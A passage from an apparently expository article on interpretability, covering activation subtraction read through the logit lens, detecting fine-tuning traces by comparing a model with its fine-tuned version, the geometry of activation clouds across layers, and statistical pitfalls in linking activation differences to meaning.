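The two prompts should also have the same token at the position being read. Tuomi compared "reading the novel" with "watching the lecture" in sentences that ended "and found it extremely dull". The difference showed "novels" and "literary" on one side and "seminar" and "attendees" on the other as early as layer 4. When one sentence ended in "boring" instead, the difference at layer 1 was six to ten times as large, and suffixes such as "ly" and "ers" filled the top ranks. Words about the novel or the lecture became prominent only at about layer 30 of 32.

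The third rule is that both prompts should predict the same next token if the aim is to see what a position stores for later use. After "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", Phi-2 predicts "is" in both cases. Subtraction cancels that shared prediction, and at layer 28 the difference shows words like "location" on one side and "denomination" and "pegged" on the other. One token later, at "is", the predictions differ, and the readout shows capital cities on one side and currencies such as "yen" and "dollar" on the other. The hot dog contrast breaks this rule at "was", so the food and animal words in the late layers are largely the two prompts' next-token predictions.

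Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's can reveal distinctions that entropy misses. Phi-2 gives a specific height for both Mount Cook in New Zealand and Mount Silverhorn, which Tuomi made up. The next-token entropy is nearly the same for the two prompts, at 2.14 and 2.36. After subtraction, the Mount Cook side shows "volcano" and "climbers", while the Silverhorn side shows only numbers.

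### Averaging over several baselines

Even a well-matched pair of prompts can differ in several ways. Tuomi therefore subtracts several baselines from the same target and averages the results, for example "hot dog" minus each of "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog". Anger appears in only one of the five baselines, so averaging cuts its weight to a fifth, while the contrast between food and animal keeps its full weight.

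The five differences had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.84 with one another at "dog", which Tuomi takes as a sign that they share one stable direction. Some of this similarity arises because all five contain the same "hot dog" state. Even if the six states were unrelated vectors of equal length, the differences would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. For the same reason, averaging cannot remove anything specific to the target. Tuomi cites the rule that averaging N differences reduces random variation by a factor of √N, but here the rule applies only to variation from the baselines. Removing what the "hot dog" state encodes about heat would require other targets, such as "corn dog".

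A simpler option, which needs no matched prompt, is to subtract the average activations of 100 ordinary sentences of the same length. In Phi-2, this brought out food words only from layer 24 onward, because the average removes what is common to English prose but not what the two dog sentences share.

### The route from "dog" to "was"

Tuomi also applied the subtraction separately to the outputs of attention and the MLPs, and proposes a chain of three steps in Phi-2. First, attention in the first layer copies "hot" to the "dog" position. The MLP at layer 4 then detects the compound noun. The difference between its outputs on the two prompts has length 20.0, against 3.8 for attention, and only the MLP's output contains "fried". Finally, an attention head at layer 5 puts 91 per cent of its weight at "was" on "dog", compared with 74 per cent in the cold dog prompt, and adds "cooked" and "eaten"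 to the stream.

To check the chain, Tuomi patched hidden states from the cold dog prompt into the hot dog prompt, one at a time.

| Position | Layer | Probability of food words | What the continuation describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 | Food ("too spicy") |
| hot | 2 | 0.13 | Food ("too hot to eat") |
| dog | 2 | 0.00 | An animal ("panting heavily") |
| dog | 8 | 0.02 | Unclear ("more appealing") |
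| dog | 20 | 0.13 | Food ("too spicy") |
| was | 2 | 0.16 | Food (compared with a hamburger) |
| was | 12 | 0.06 | Food (put in an oven) |
| was | 20 | 0.00 | An animal ("shivering") |

The table supports the overall route. By layer 2 the information is at "dog" and no longer depends on "hot", and by layer 20 it has moved to "was". The table does not confirm the role of the layer 5 head, which Tuomi did not patch separately. Replacing "dog" at layer 8, three layers after that head, still removes nearly all of the food prediction. Either most of the food information moves later, or animal content that arrives later can override what the head wrote. Tuomi describes the patching as a qualitative trace and notes that other parts of a model can compensate for a patched component.

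Tuomi repeated the readout, but not the patching, on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Food words appeared at "was" in both, from layer 14 in Pythia and layer 12 in Qwen. At "dog", the best food token in a single contrast ranked 17th in Pythia and 60th in Qwen. Averaging over the five baselines improved these ranks to 3rd and 20th. Tuomi also trained a linear probe to separate food nouns from animal nouns. In all three models, it classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with probability of at least 0.99. All three models therefore represent the distinction at "dog", even where the readout shows no food word there. Tuomi did not test whether the two smaller models send this information to "was" by the same route as the largest model, or whether they use it there.

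### Five networks that differ only in initialisation

The words in a readout may depend as much on the particular network as on the distinction. Tuomi read four contrasts in five versions of Pythia-410M that share their architecture, tokenizer and training data but started from different random weights. The contrasts were wonderful versus terrible films, hot versus cold metal, tomorrow versus yesterday, and a childhood in Paris versus one in Tokyo.

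The average overlap between the top ten tokens of two versions was 0.08, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists, or about one and a half shared tokens out of ten. The distinction still held in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, with the difference favouring words for the first concept over words for its opposite. For Paris against Tokyo, every version had "Alger" among its top tokens, followed by "France" in three, "Québec" in one and "Belgium" in one. Tuomi concludes that researchers should check a distinction with chosen words or an intervention and not treat the top tokens as a code that networks share.

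That advice is sound, but the control is weaker than it looks. Three of the four contrasts break the rule about matching the current token, since Tuomi reads them at "hot" and "cold", "tomorrow" and "yesterday", and "French" and "Japanese". A network could pass those tests only because its input contains the word in question. The film contrast is properly matched, at "I", and it also held in all five versions, but its top tokens were fragments and unrelated words such as "aug", "tail" and "capturing". Low overlap between such lists may mean that each network expresses sentiment through different tokens, or that small models produce mostly noise at this position.

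### When states converge but predictions diverge

In August 2026, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra reported results that seemed to show hidden states converging while predictions diverged. Their paper, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compares the hidden states at a word such as "bank" or "mouse" in pairs of sentences that use it in different senses. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, using about 240 to 260 sentence pairs for each model. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the two hidden states (one minus their cosine similarity) and the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions from the logit lens.

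| Cosine distance, words with unrelated senses | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The distance peaked in the middle layers of all three models, while the KL divergence was highest in the late layers. In GPT-2, the KL divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late ones.

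Both can be true because cosine distance treats all directions alike, whereas the unembedding is much more sensitive to some than to others. For example, two hidden states of length 1 might differ in a middle layer by a vector of length 1.0, with a component of only 0.1 along the direction for "delicious". In a late layer, the difference might shrink to 0.8 but have a component of 0.6 along that direction. The cosine distance is half the squared length of the difference, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.32. If the token's row in the unembedding has length 10, the gap between the two prompts in the logit of "delicious" rises from 1 to 6.

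The hot dog contrast shows this kind of turn. The share of the difference that lies along a food token is under 0.7 per cent in layers 10 to 16 and reaches 1.9 per cent at layer 24. This is only one pair of prompts in one model, but it suggests that the difference between two states can turn towards the vocabulary late in the network, whether or not the states are moving apart.

The divergence that Scott and colleagues report is probably large for another reason as well. Their description of the logit lens leaves out the final normalisation. Late hidden states have large norms, so omitting this step would sharpen the distributions and inflate the KL divergence. A mean of 16.5 nats would imply that tokens likely in one context typically have a probability of less than one in ten million in the other.

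The choice of sentences is a more basic problem, because the state at a word in a decoder-only model depends only on the text up to that word. The pairs that passed the study's checks for all three models include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". Both begin "I need a pen", so the hidden states at "pen" are identical at every layer. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the state at "bank" depends only on "The bank". Much of the measured distance must therefore reflect differences in the preceding words, not in the sense of the ambiguous one. Tuomi avoids this by putting the clue before the ambiguous word. Subtracting the state at "bank" in "The closed bank was" from the state at "bank" in "The steep bank was" gives "slopes" and "erosion" on one side and "branch" on the other.

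Scott and colleagues included a control for word order, which compared, for instance, "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the distances were less than half those for the ambiguous words. But these sentences share a topic and all their words, so two unrelated sentences that use "bank" in the same sense would be a better comparison.

They also patched the state at the ambiguous word with the state from the other sentence. After patching in early layers, about 23 to 34 per cent of the top ten predictions matched those of the other sentence, compared with 95 to 97 per cent in late layers. They take this as causal evidence that late states still carry the distinction. An effect this strong in late layers is only plausible if they read the prediction at the patched position, since patching "dog" at layer 20 hardly changed what Phi-2 predicted at "was".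 At the patched position, the last layer's state completely determines the prediction, so near-total agreement there is guaranteed. The claim that convergence doesn't erase the distinction is still correct, because the final predictions differ.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

The subtraction also works with one prompt and two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a version fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through both models. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences over the texts. Because both models read the same text, a difference at the first token comes from the training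 and not from a mismatch between prompts, such as a capital letter.

They interpret the average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a short prompt and records the model's next-token prediction. They also add the difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it generates text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the top Patchscope token was "Culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with cakes. In a model trained on risky financial advice, adding the difference turned an answer to a request for a joke into a pitch for growth stocks.

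To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, had learned. With ADL and up to five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without ADL did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The agent with ADL gave detailed answers, graded 4 or 5 out of 5, for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without it.

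They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. All the training texts share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models. On unrelated text it fell in two of them, as expected if the trace is overfitting. In the third, a small Gemma model, it rose slightly, but replacing activations along other directions raised it about as much.

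Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts already weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of the two, the agent's average grade was at most 2 for every model. But the added text also made the models absorb the intended false facts less well, especially the Llama model.

Researchers often train narrow models to stand in for problems that might arise in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues caution that such strong traces suggest these models are unrealistic test cases. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, so ADL would probably do much worse on a typical commercial model than the 91 per cent it achieved on narrowly fine-tuned ones.

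Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) later repeated part of the evaluation in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using three models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. ADL earned an average grade of 3.55 out of 5, against 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. They also tested a separate network that describes activations in ordinary sentences, which scored 2.67. This network also provides a check on subtraction that doesn't depend on the unembedding. They gave it combinations of states from a single model, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

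*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* replaced the logit lens in ADL with the Jacobian lens and got mixed results. It also found that ADL can detect a learned behaviour only if the behaviour leaves a trace on ordinary text. For each altered model, the paper trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. This control serves the same purpose in a comparison between models as a matched prompt does in a comparison between prompts. In two other uses of the subtraction, apparent detections relative to the original model also appeared in the controls, so they reflected the text used in fine-tuning rather than the learned behaviour.

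## Clouds of activations and how layers reshape them

Subtracting one average hidden state from another gives the distance and direction between the centres of two activation distributions, or clouds. It does not measure how widely each cloud spreads around its centre, so it cannot distinguish two separate clouds from two that largely overlap. It also does not show whether a cloud is a single mass or several clusters. We need the whole distribution to see these properties and what a layer does to a cloud.

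### Concepts as regions

Tristan Trim's post *Zoom Out* proposes describing a neural network entirely in terms of such distributions. The title alludes to "Zoom In", in which Chris Olah suggested explaining networks through features and the circuits that connect them.

Trim gives the example of a network that labels images as cats or dogs. Every possible image is a point in the input space. Cat images form one distribution and dog images another, and the two may touch where an image could show either animal. The output space has far fewer dimensions. If the network has two outputs, cats should land near (1, 0), dogs near (0, 1), images of neither near (0, 0) and ambiguous images near (0.5, 0.5). Each layer in between maps one space to the next by rotating, stretching and shifting it, then applying an activation function that folds or flattens part of it. ReLU, a common activation function,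 replaces every negative coordinate with zero, so points that differ only in how negative a coordinate is end up in the same place. On this view, a concept is a boundary, or a set of boundaries, around particular locations in a space.

Trim argues that position is fundamental and that a meaningful direction may hold only locally and change with distance, like the wind direction on a weather map. The more common view treats a feature as a direction, so a hidden state represents "cat" more strongly the further it extends along the cat direction. On that view, the output (10, 0) should be ten times as cat-like as (1, 0), and (−1, 0) should be the opposite of a cat. But if training never constrained what lands at (10, 0) or (−1, 0), Trim expects to find whatever was easiest for the network to push there.

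The (10, 0) example doesn't carry over directly to most language models. A standard transformer normalises the hidden state before each sub-layer, so the next sub-layer would receive almost the same input from (10, 0) as from (1, 0). With length removed, a position is a point on a sphere, and a region is a patch of that sphere. The two views still differ, because a direction can have the same meaning everywhere on the sphere or only within one patch.

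The geometric picture is not new for simple networks. One commenter said the folding and squashing resembled "old-school" explanations of multilayer perceptrons, and Trim replied that an article by Olah was among his sources. Another commenter asked whether the picture still works for transformers. Trim said he had no good answer yet, since he had worked only with plain and convolutional networks. He suspected that a transformer is equivalent to a very large plain network with rules for its weights, just as a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with most weights set to zero and the rest shared. Attention is harder to describe this way because it computes its mixing weights from the input, whereas a plain network's weights are fixed after training. A transformer layer also maps a whole sequence of hidden states at once, so we can't follow a single point's path in isolation.

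### Polytopes and stable regions

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues gave a more exact account of regions, which they call the polytope lens. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The inputs for which the sum is zero form a flat boundary, with the neuron active on one side and inactive on the other. Together, the neurons divide the input space into convex cells, or polytopes. No neuron switches on or off within a polytope, so the network acts there as a single affine map. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one neuron, so their maps are usually similar. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that transform their inputs in similar ways.

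They tested three predictions. The first was that small regions of activation space should each have one meaning. They clustered activations from GPT-2 and from an image classifier, InceptionV1, and most clusters had a recognisable theme, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Clustering only the neurons' on-off patterns also produced clusters with recognisable themes. However, most of the directions they found with a standard factorisation method also had a single theme, so this test does not favour regions over directions.

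They also predicted more polytope boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The image classifier showed this difference, which was small but significant and became more robust in later layers. Finally, they expected boundaries to be dense wherever scaling an activation up or down changed the predicted class, but this only partly held. The boundaries were concentrated in a shell around the origin, and scaling an activation up often changed the class where boundaries were sparse.

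The exact theory covers networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, and its attention is not piecewise linear either. For smooth activation functions, Black and colleagues cite an extension that uses probabilities instead of on-off codes. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so researchers can only study groups of them.

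The commenter who mentioned multilayer perceptrons also connected Trim's proposal to stable regions, which are areas where moving a hidden state barely changes the model's output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for them by moving between two prompts in small steps. They took the hidden states A and B at the last token of each prompt after the first layer, replaced A with

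A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, jumped over a short stretch and then levelled off. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models gave a nearly straight line. The main tests covered OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

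Each of these paths seemed to cross one boundary between stable regions, but in the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's MLP had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. Individual polytopes are therefore much too small to correspond to Trim's concepts, though a large group of them might. The points between A and B are also artificial, and there may be no prompt that produces them. The experiment shows how later layers respond to different positions, but not where the clouds of real hidden states lie.

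### Directions that hold within a region

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine the two views. Their model assigns each hidden state h to a region k and writes it as

h = c(k) + B(k) z + noise,

where c(k) is the region's centre, the columns of B(k) are ten directions specific to that region, and z says how far to move along each. The position decides which region applies, and directions describe the variation inside it. This is close to Trim's suggestion that directions are local. It is also economical. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, B(k) has about 41,000 entries, while a full covariance matrix would have 8.4 million distinct ones.

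Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 such mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, to two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each fit used 100 million activations. GPT-5-mini then labelled a sample of the regions as broad, such as one covering films of many genres, or narrow, such as one centred on the token "National". In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, but Llama's regions stayed mostly broad even with 32,000. Neighbouring regions often had related themes, so a concept such as emotion may span several of them.

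A mixture model divides any cloud into regions, even a smooth one without gaps, so a good fit does not show that the language model uses separate regions. Shafran and colleagues found better evidence by intervening on hidden states. In most settings, moving a hidden state towards a region's centre steered the generated text better than using directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a sum of a few directions shared across the whole space.

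*Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* suggests a simpler way to explore a region, which requires no fitting. One picks an example, finds the examples with the closest activations and looks for what they have in common. The post applies this to a small transformer trained to add four-digit numbers, and describes separate steps for selecting digits and handling the carry. Its evidence is an interactive demonstration, with no numerical test.

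### Folding and gluing

Trim's follow-up post, *Semantic Topological Spaces*, argues that each layer "does nothing or throws something away". "Nothing" is meant topologically, so a layer that does nothing can still stretch or bend the space, but it can't tear it or glue parts of it together. A layer can lose information by projecting into fewer dimensions, as when a sphere is flattened into a disc and its front and back coincide. It can also fold the space. Leaky ReLU keeps different numbers different because it only shrinks negative numbers, while ordinary ReLU maps them all to zero.

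A transformer layer adds its output to its input in the residual stream, so it can keep information that its activation function alone would lose. For example, x + ReLU(x) loses no information, because its slope is 1 for negative x and 2 for positive x. But x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which folds the line in half. Whether a layer loses information therefore depends on its weights as well as its activation function.

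Trim claims that successive layers move in roughly equal steps along a continuous path from the geometry of the input space to that of the output space. He also claims that the output space is a quotient of the input space, which means the input space with all points that produce the same output glued together. He originally wrote "subspace", but changed it after a reader pointed out that gluing the ends of an interval gives a circle, which is not a subspace of any interval.

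For the cat and dog network, the second claim follows from a standard theorem, since pixel values are bounded and the network is continuous, but its usefulness is less clear. One commenter objected that if "nearby" means similar in meaning, the network may no longer be continuous, and that defining the output topology to make it continuous would be uninformative. Trim agreed that this gives nothing immediately, but thought it could lead to useful questions, such as whether all the images the network confidently labels as cats are cats. He also accepted that the claim might fail for transformers. For text, the claim has little content because the prompts of a given length form a finite set of points with no continuous path between them.

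### How much two clouds overlap

The idea that layers can only lose information is more useful in a statistical form. Suppose we have equal numbers of hidden states from questions about cats and questions about dogs, and along one dimension each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best way to classify a hidden state from its value on that dimension is to choose the group with the nearer mean. This is correct with probability Φ(d/2), where d is the distance between the means and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

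| Distance between means | Best possible accuracy | Peaks in the combined cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 |

The combined cloud has two peaks only when the means are more than 2 apart. Searching for peaks would therefore miss a difference that a classifier can detect with 84 per cent accuracy.

Looking at one dimension at a time can also hide a difference. If the means are 1 apart in each of 16 independent dimensions, the distance between the centres is √16, or 4. A classifier that uses all 16 dimensions is right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a classifier that uses only one.

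An MLP cannot reduce the overlap between two clouds at one position. Its output depends only on the hidden state h at that position, so the new state, after the MLP's output is added to the residual stream, is a fixed function g(h). Any rule r that classifies the new states gives the answer r(g(h)), which we could have computed from h before the MLP. The best possible accuracy therefore cannot rise. This is an instance of the data processing inequality.

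For example, an MLP might multiply the cat and dog states by 4. The distance between their means would grow from 1 to 4, but their standard deviations would also grow from 1 to 4, so the best accuracy would stay at 69 per cent. A non-linear function can even increase the distance relative to the spread without improving accuracy. Suppose two normal clouds have means 4 standard deviations apart, and a function replaces every value below the midpoint with −1 and every value above it with 1. The means are now 6.4 standard deviations apart, which would imply 99.9 per cent accuracy if the new clouds were also normal. Accuracy actually stays at 98 per cent, because the points that were on the wrong side of the midpoint remain there. The distance between two means, even measured in standard deviations, therefore does not reliably show whether a layer has made two groups easier to tell apart.

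An MLP can still make two clouds linearly separable, so that a flat boundary divides them. Suppose the cat states lie between −1 and 1 on a line, while half the dog states lie between −3 and −2 and half between 2 and 3. The clouds don't overlap, but a single cutoff classifies at most 75 per cent of the points correctly. Two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the MLP can write the result into another dimension. A cutoff at 1.5 on that dimension then separates the cats from the dogs. An affine map alone could not do this, as Black and colleagues point out. Linear separability matters because attention heads and the unembedding read the stream through linear maps.

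Attention can reduce the overlap at a position because its output also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions. This is how Phi-2 distinguishes the "dog" in "hot dog" from the "dog" in "cold dog". Attention can also combine weak evidence. Suppose 16 earlier positions each contain an independent reading, with means 1 apart for the two classes and a standard deviation of 1. A head that averages the readings keeps the means 1 apart but reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, which raises the best possible accuracy from 69 to 98 per cent. Readings from real text would usually be correlated, which would make the gain smaller.

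The data processing inequality still applies to the sequence as a whole. Attention cannot make two sets of prompts easier to tell apart than they already were given all their tokens, but it can gather information into one position, such as the last, where the model makes its prediction.

This affects how to interpret a probe's accuracy. If a linear probe becomes more accurate after an MLP, the MLP may have rearranged information that was already there. If the best possible accuracy at a position rises from one layer to the next, attention must be responsible. In practice, researchers cannot measure the best possible accuracy directly, because any classifier they train on a limited sample may fall short of it.

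### An average path through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, tracked a cloud of activations through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran several thousand of them through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. The states travelled together along a common path, with individual variation around it, rather than scattering through all 1,024 dimensions.

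To see how many dimensions matter, Sarfati and colleagues found the directions in which the cloud extends furthest at each layer and kept only the first K. With K at 256, the KL divergence between the resulting and original next-token distributions was about 10 per cent of the typical divergence for unrelated texts. They conclude that the paths lie on a curved surface of about 256 dimensions. Viswanathan and colleagues give a much lower intrinsic dimension for last tokens, around 40, but 256 is the number of axes needed to describe the surface, which can exceed its intrinsic dimension. A circle needs two axes, yet its intrinsic dimension is one because a point on it can move in only one independent direction.

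Sarfati and colleagues then approximated the path from layer ℓ to a later layer ℓ + k with

h(ℓ + k) = U(ℓ + k) Λ U(ℓ)ᵀ h(ℓ) + w.

The columns of U(ℓ) are the cloud's main directions at layer ℓ. The formula expresses a hidden state in these directions, scales each coordinate to match the change in the cloud's extent, and rotates the result into the main directions at the later layer. The last term, w, is normally distributed noise whose variance grows by about 20 per cent per layer. The transformer is deterministic, so the noise stands for everything that a linear map of one hidden state leaves out, including what attention brings in from other tokens.

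The predicted clouds closely resembled the real ones even before the noise was added, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with only 46 to 61 per cent accuracy. Part of this match is guaranteed, because the matrices come from the real clouds at both layers, which gives the predicted cloud the same mean squared extent in every direction as the real one. The size of the error depended only on the target layer, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 was no more accurate than predicting it from layer 10. The formula therefore describes how the cloud as a whole turns and stretches much better than it describes the path of any one text. Predicting that the hidden state stays the same from one layer to the next would have been a useful baseline.

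The controls show that the pattern depends on training. With random weights, the paths were straight and almost parallel, and the errors were far from normally distributed. When Sarfati and colleagues randomised only layers 13 to 24, the states stopped moving along a path after layer 12 and spread out only slightly. Random sequences of tokens followed a path close to that of real text in the trained model, but a linear classifier could separate the two clouds at every layer.

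The same formula worked for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except that the error was unexpectedly large at the last layer of Mistral and both Llama 3.2 models. Belrose and colleagues had already found a sharp change in covariance at the final layer of models without chat training, so fine-tuning, which Sarfati and colleagues suggest as a possible cause, is not needed to explain the error. The last layer may differ because its output has to work as input to the unembedding instead of another layer.

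### Subjects early, answers late

*Walden* has no task or labelled groups, so it cannot show whether clouds divide by task-relevant properties. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues used 9,181 questions from MMLU, each with a subject and a correct answer (A, B, C or D). They compared Llama and Mistral models given up to five worked examples in the prompt with models they had fine-tuned to reach similar accuracy without examples.

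At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token and looked for peaks in the density of the cloud. They estimated the density at a point from the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour, assigned the surrounding points to each peak, and merged two peaks if the dip between them was small enough to be due to chance. Unlike many clustering methods, this method does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance. They compared the clusters with the subjects or the answers using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

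| Model | Subject ARI, five examples (early peak) | Answer ARI, fine-tuned (later layers) | Answer ARI, five examples (later layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | About 0.25 | Below 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | About 0.45 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | About 0.20 | Below 0.05 |

With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B grouped questions on the same subject together by about the fourth of its 32 layers. In 75 of the 77 clusters there, more than 80 per cent of the points came from a single subject, and clusters for related subjects tended to be close together. Without examples, the subject ARI stayed below 0.27 in all three models. MMLU prompts normally end with the same words, such as "Answer:", so the hidden states at the last token would start out identical. Attention must then have moved information about the subject to that token within the first few layers.

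The worked examples may exaggerate this grouping. Doimo and colleagues drew them from a set with only five examples per subject. If each question came with examples from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all five-example prompts on one subject contained the same five examples, though not always in the same order. The prompts' hidden states could cluster because of this shared text, even if the states did not encode the subject. Giving every question examples from mixed subjects would distinguish between these two explanations.

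The structure changed abruptly around the middle of the network. In Llama-3-8B with worked examples, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20 after layer 16, and intrinsic dimension peaked near the same layer. In the fine-tuned version, four or five large clusters then contained more than 70 per cent of the points, and over 90 per cent of the points in these clusters had the same answer letter. Fine-tuning also changed the second half of the network more than the first. This abrupt change does not fit Trim's claim that layers move in roughly equal steps, and neither does the unusual last layer in several of Sarfati and colleagues' models.

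With five examples, the smaller models had a low answer ARI but were about as accurate as their fine-tuned versions, so their final hidden states must have distinguished the letters about as well. Doimo and colleagues explain that points can be on the correct side of a decision boundary without forming a separate peak, as with the two normal clouds whose means are 2 apart. Fine-tuning seems to push the points further from the boundary. In Llama-3-70B, worked examples alone had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the difference between the two methods shrinks as models become more accurate.

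Density estimates are less reliable in high dimensions. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work that found them reliable up to 15 to 20 dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension in their models ranged from 4 to 22. It was highest near the middle layers, so the number of clusters there is less certain than in the early layers.

### What shape is a cloud?

The overlap example used normal clouds for convenience, but real activations are only roughly normal. *Expected Attention* (2025), which uses a normal approximation to compress a model's memory of earlier tokens, found that the hidden states entering the MLPs mostly have a single peak and look approximately normal, apart from a few extreme outliers. It also cites earlier work in which activations inside the attention and MLP sub-layers had a sharper peak and heavier tails.

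An independent researcher fitted a range of distributions to hidden states from three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, using sentences on ten subjects in 12 styles or languages. In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fitted best in 85 per cent of cases. These resemble a normal distribution but have heavier tails. The GPT-2 models had even heavier tails in 37 per cent of cases. Small secondary peaks also appeared on both sides of the main one, most clearly for Japanese sentences. The researcher concluded that mixtures of heavy-tailed distributions would suit anomaly detection better than mixtures of normal ones.

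These fits pool the numbers from all dimensions into one histogram, so they do not describe the shape of the cloud. Pooling can create heavy tails even when every dimension is exactly normal. Suppose all dimensions have a mean of zero, but half have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 3. The pooled numbers then have an excess kurtosis of 1.9. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and is 0 for a normal distribution and 1.2 for a logistic one. A dimension whose mean is far from zero would add a small peak to one side. The secondary peaks may therefore come from a few unusual dimensions rather than from separate groups of texts. Fitting each dimension separately would test this, but would miss clusters that appear only in combinations of dimensions.

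Some of the outliers are whole hidden states, such as the very long one at the first token in Phi-2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once such a massive activation appears in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state at that token keeps almost the same length and direction in later layers, whatever the input. These states form a tight, separate cluster far from the rest of the cloud. Because they barely vary with the input, they carry little information about which task a prompt contains, but including them would greatly distort a cloud's mean and covariance.

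## When a statistical difference corresponds to a difference in meaning

Suppose we record hidden states at layer 12 for 100 questions about cats and 100 about dogs, and the two averages differ. We need four premises to conclude that the model distinguishes cats from dogs at that layer and that this distinction affects its answers.

1. The two groups of activations differ.
2. The difference lines up with a difference in meaning.
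3. It holds on new inputs.
4. The model uses it.

The first three premises concern what the activations contain, and each can be false even when the data look convincing. The fourth can be tested only by intervening on the model.

### Chance, confounds and familiar inputs

Two samples in a space with thousands of dimensions always differ, even when they come from the same distribution. Suppose hidden states have 2,048 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw 200 states and split them at random into two groups of 100, the group means will typically differ by about 0.14 in each dimension, which adds up to a distance of about 6.4 over all 2,048. If the true distance were 6.4, a classifier would almost never be wrong, but here it is zero, so accuracy on new states would be 50 per cent. A linear classifier could still almost always separate the original 200 states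 perfectly, whatever labels we gave them. It would also be a mistake to conclude that two groups are the same because they don't form separate density peaks.

The main threat to the second premise is that prompts with different meanings usually differ in other ways. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, recorded hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on prompts that named the 48 contiguous US states. The direction of greatest variation reflected tokenization, separating states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The model also reads years digit by digit, and prompts for 1735, 1835 and 1935 produced similar hidden states because those years end in the same digits.

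This could easily mislead a researcher who compared Atlantic coast states with the rest. Six of the 14 coastal states have two-word names (43%), compared with four of the other 34 (12%). A difference between the groups might therefore have nothing to do with geography.

Testing on new inputs would not necessarily expose the mistake. A classifier that had learned to detect two-word names would still do better than chance on coastal states it had never seen, because they also have two-word names more often. Success on held-out data rules out chance, but it rules out a confound only if the confound and the meaning are not correlated in the new inputs. For example, the researcher could test only states with one-word names, or refer to New York as "the state whose capital is Albany".

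### Human labels and expected continuations

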